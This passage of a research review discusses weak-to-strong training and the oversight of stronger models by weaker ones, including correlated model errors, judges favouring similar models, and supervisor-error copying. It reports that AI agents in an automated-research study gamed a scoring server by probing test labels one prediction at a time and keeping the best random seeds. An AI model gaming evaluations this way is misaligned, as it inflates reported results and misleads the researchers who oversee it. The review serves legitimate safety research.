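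Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 language models from early 2025 or before on two hard multiple-choice tests, comparing each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, the errors of a panel of assistants from different companies will overlap more as the assistants improve, even though each makes fewer.

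In weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors at the start. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. On average, students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors and 86.3% for students trained on correct labels.

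This study also provides a rare direct measure of copying. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student got right when trained on correct labels. A student trained on the supervisor's labels got 71.9% of these right. On the other 28%, it gave the supervisor's wrong answer, though it could evidently have done better, despite a confidence term in its training objective. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time, so it had learned something from the supervisor that correct labels on other examples had not taught it.

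Supervisors that judge answers also favour models like themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Goel and colleagues found that this preference remained across nine judges after controlling for accuracy. An overseer whose assistants are copies of the model in training is an extreme case of this similarity. The assistants are likely to make the same mistakes as the model, so the model could repeat those mistakes without learning anything about its overseer.

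### New methods and automated researchers

Several recent methods try to teach the student what the weak model learned without passing on its other habits. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that direct imitation pulls the student down to a less capable model's level. Its method takes two small models, one better at the task than the other, and adds the difference between their predictions to the student's own. *Allspark* (2026) describes other methods that use the change reinforcement learning made to a small model.

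Suppose a small model's score for a wrong answer exceeds its score for the right one by 2 before training and by 1.5 afterwards. A student that imitated the trained model would learn to prefer the wrong answer, but a student that learned only from the change in scores would move 0.5 towards the right one. Subtracting the earlier scores cancels mistakes the small model had before training, but not mistakes it picked up during training, for example from an overseer who was consistently wrong about something.

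In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, look for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The larger model had to learn to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The agents worked in parallel, each starting from a different research direction. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The agents reached 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

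Some of the agents' methods deal with the supervisor's mistakes directly. One, with a PGR of 78%, estimates how likely the weak model is to be wrong on each example, from signs such as its confidence and whether the stronger model agrees. It then corrects the labels and trains the student on them. Another, with a PGR of 75%, keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the patterns in the stronger model's internal representation. This works when mistakes don't fit those patterns, but the filter would keep a systematic mistake that the stronger model can predict, because it fits them too.

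The 97% is probably an overestimate, because the agents could submit answers to the scoring server without limit. Some worked out the correct test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, and others tried many random seeds and kept the best. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the methods on other kinds of data. The best method also worked for checking maths answers and computer code, while the other worked on maths but failed on code. When they used one of the agents' top methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough for the method to use.

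The agents could search so quickly because they received a score from a server showing how close each attempt came to the correct answers. A follow-up from Anthropic applied the same approach to problems such as deception and sycophancy, and scored methods by how much of the gap to a perfect safety result they closed. Neither kind of score is available on questions where nobody knows the answer, so developers would have to find a method on questions they can check and trust it on the rest.

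### How the experiments differ from a human overseer

Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic for two reasons. The first is that their supervisors' mistakes may be unusually hard for current students to imitate. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including human errors, but on little or nothing about the mistakes a particular small model makes. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say.

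One experiment made the supervisor extremely easy to copy by adding its verdict to each question as an opinion, so the student could match every label by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 20% on the ordinary questions to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. The student knew as much about the subject as before, but it stopped using that knowledge because copying had become easier. The argument about the difficulty of translation and simulation predicts this result.

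Students copy some kinds of mistakes more than others, even when the number of mistakes is the same. In another test, the researchers flipped correct labels to match a weak model's error rate. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, students learned the false pattern much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors. When they flipped labels at random, students largely ignored the errors. A human overseer who always misjudges a certain kind of camera footage is more like the case with the longest questions than the random one.

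The second reason is that the student may have seen the answers before. The internet is full of material like school science questions, so the weak labels may only need to draw out what the student already learned from people's explanations. Knowledge that no person has would not be explained in the training data, and might be harder to draw out.

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment that avoids this problem. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right 56.6% of the time. The student used a representation from DINO, a vision model trained on images without labels. The student was right 64.2% of the time when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, a PGR of 41.5%. So a student can recover knowledge that nobody had labelled for it. But the categories are easy for people to recognize, and there is no more reason to expect DINO to be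 good at predicting AlexNet than to expect a language model to be good at predicting a small relative.

The experiments with debate and with combined supervisors changed both the accuracy and the source of the labels, so their gains could come entirely from better labels. A closer test would let the student learn the supervisor's habits before training begins. Researchers could pretrain one student on thousands of past verdicts from an unaided supervisor, and another on as many from the same supervisor with AI help. They would then train each student on questions where the two kinds of verdict had the same error rate, and count how many of the supervisor's mistakes it repeated on questions that a student trained on correct labels would get right. If AI help makes an overseer harder to simulate, the second student should repeat fewer mistakes.
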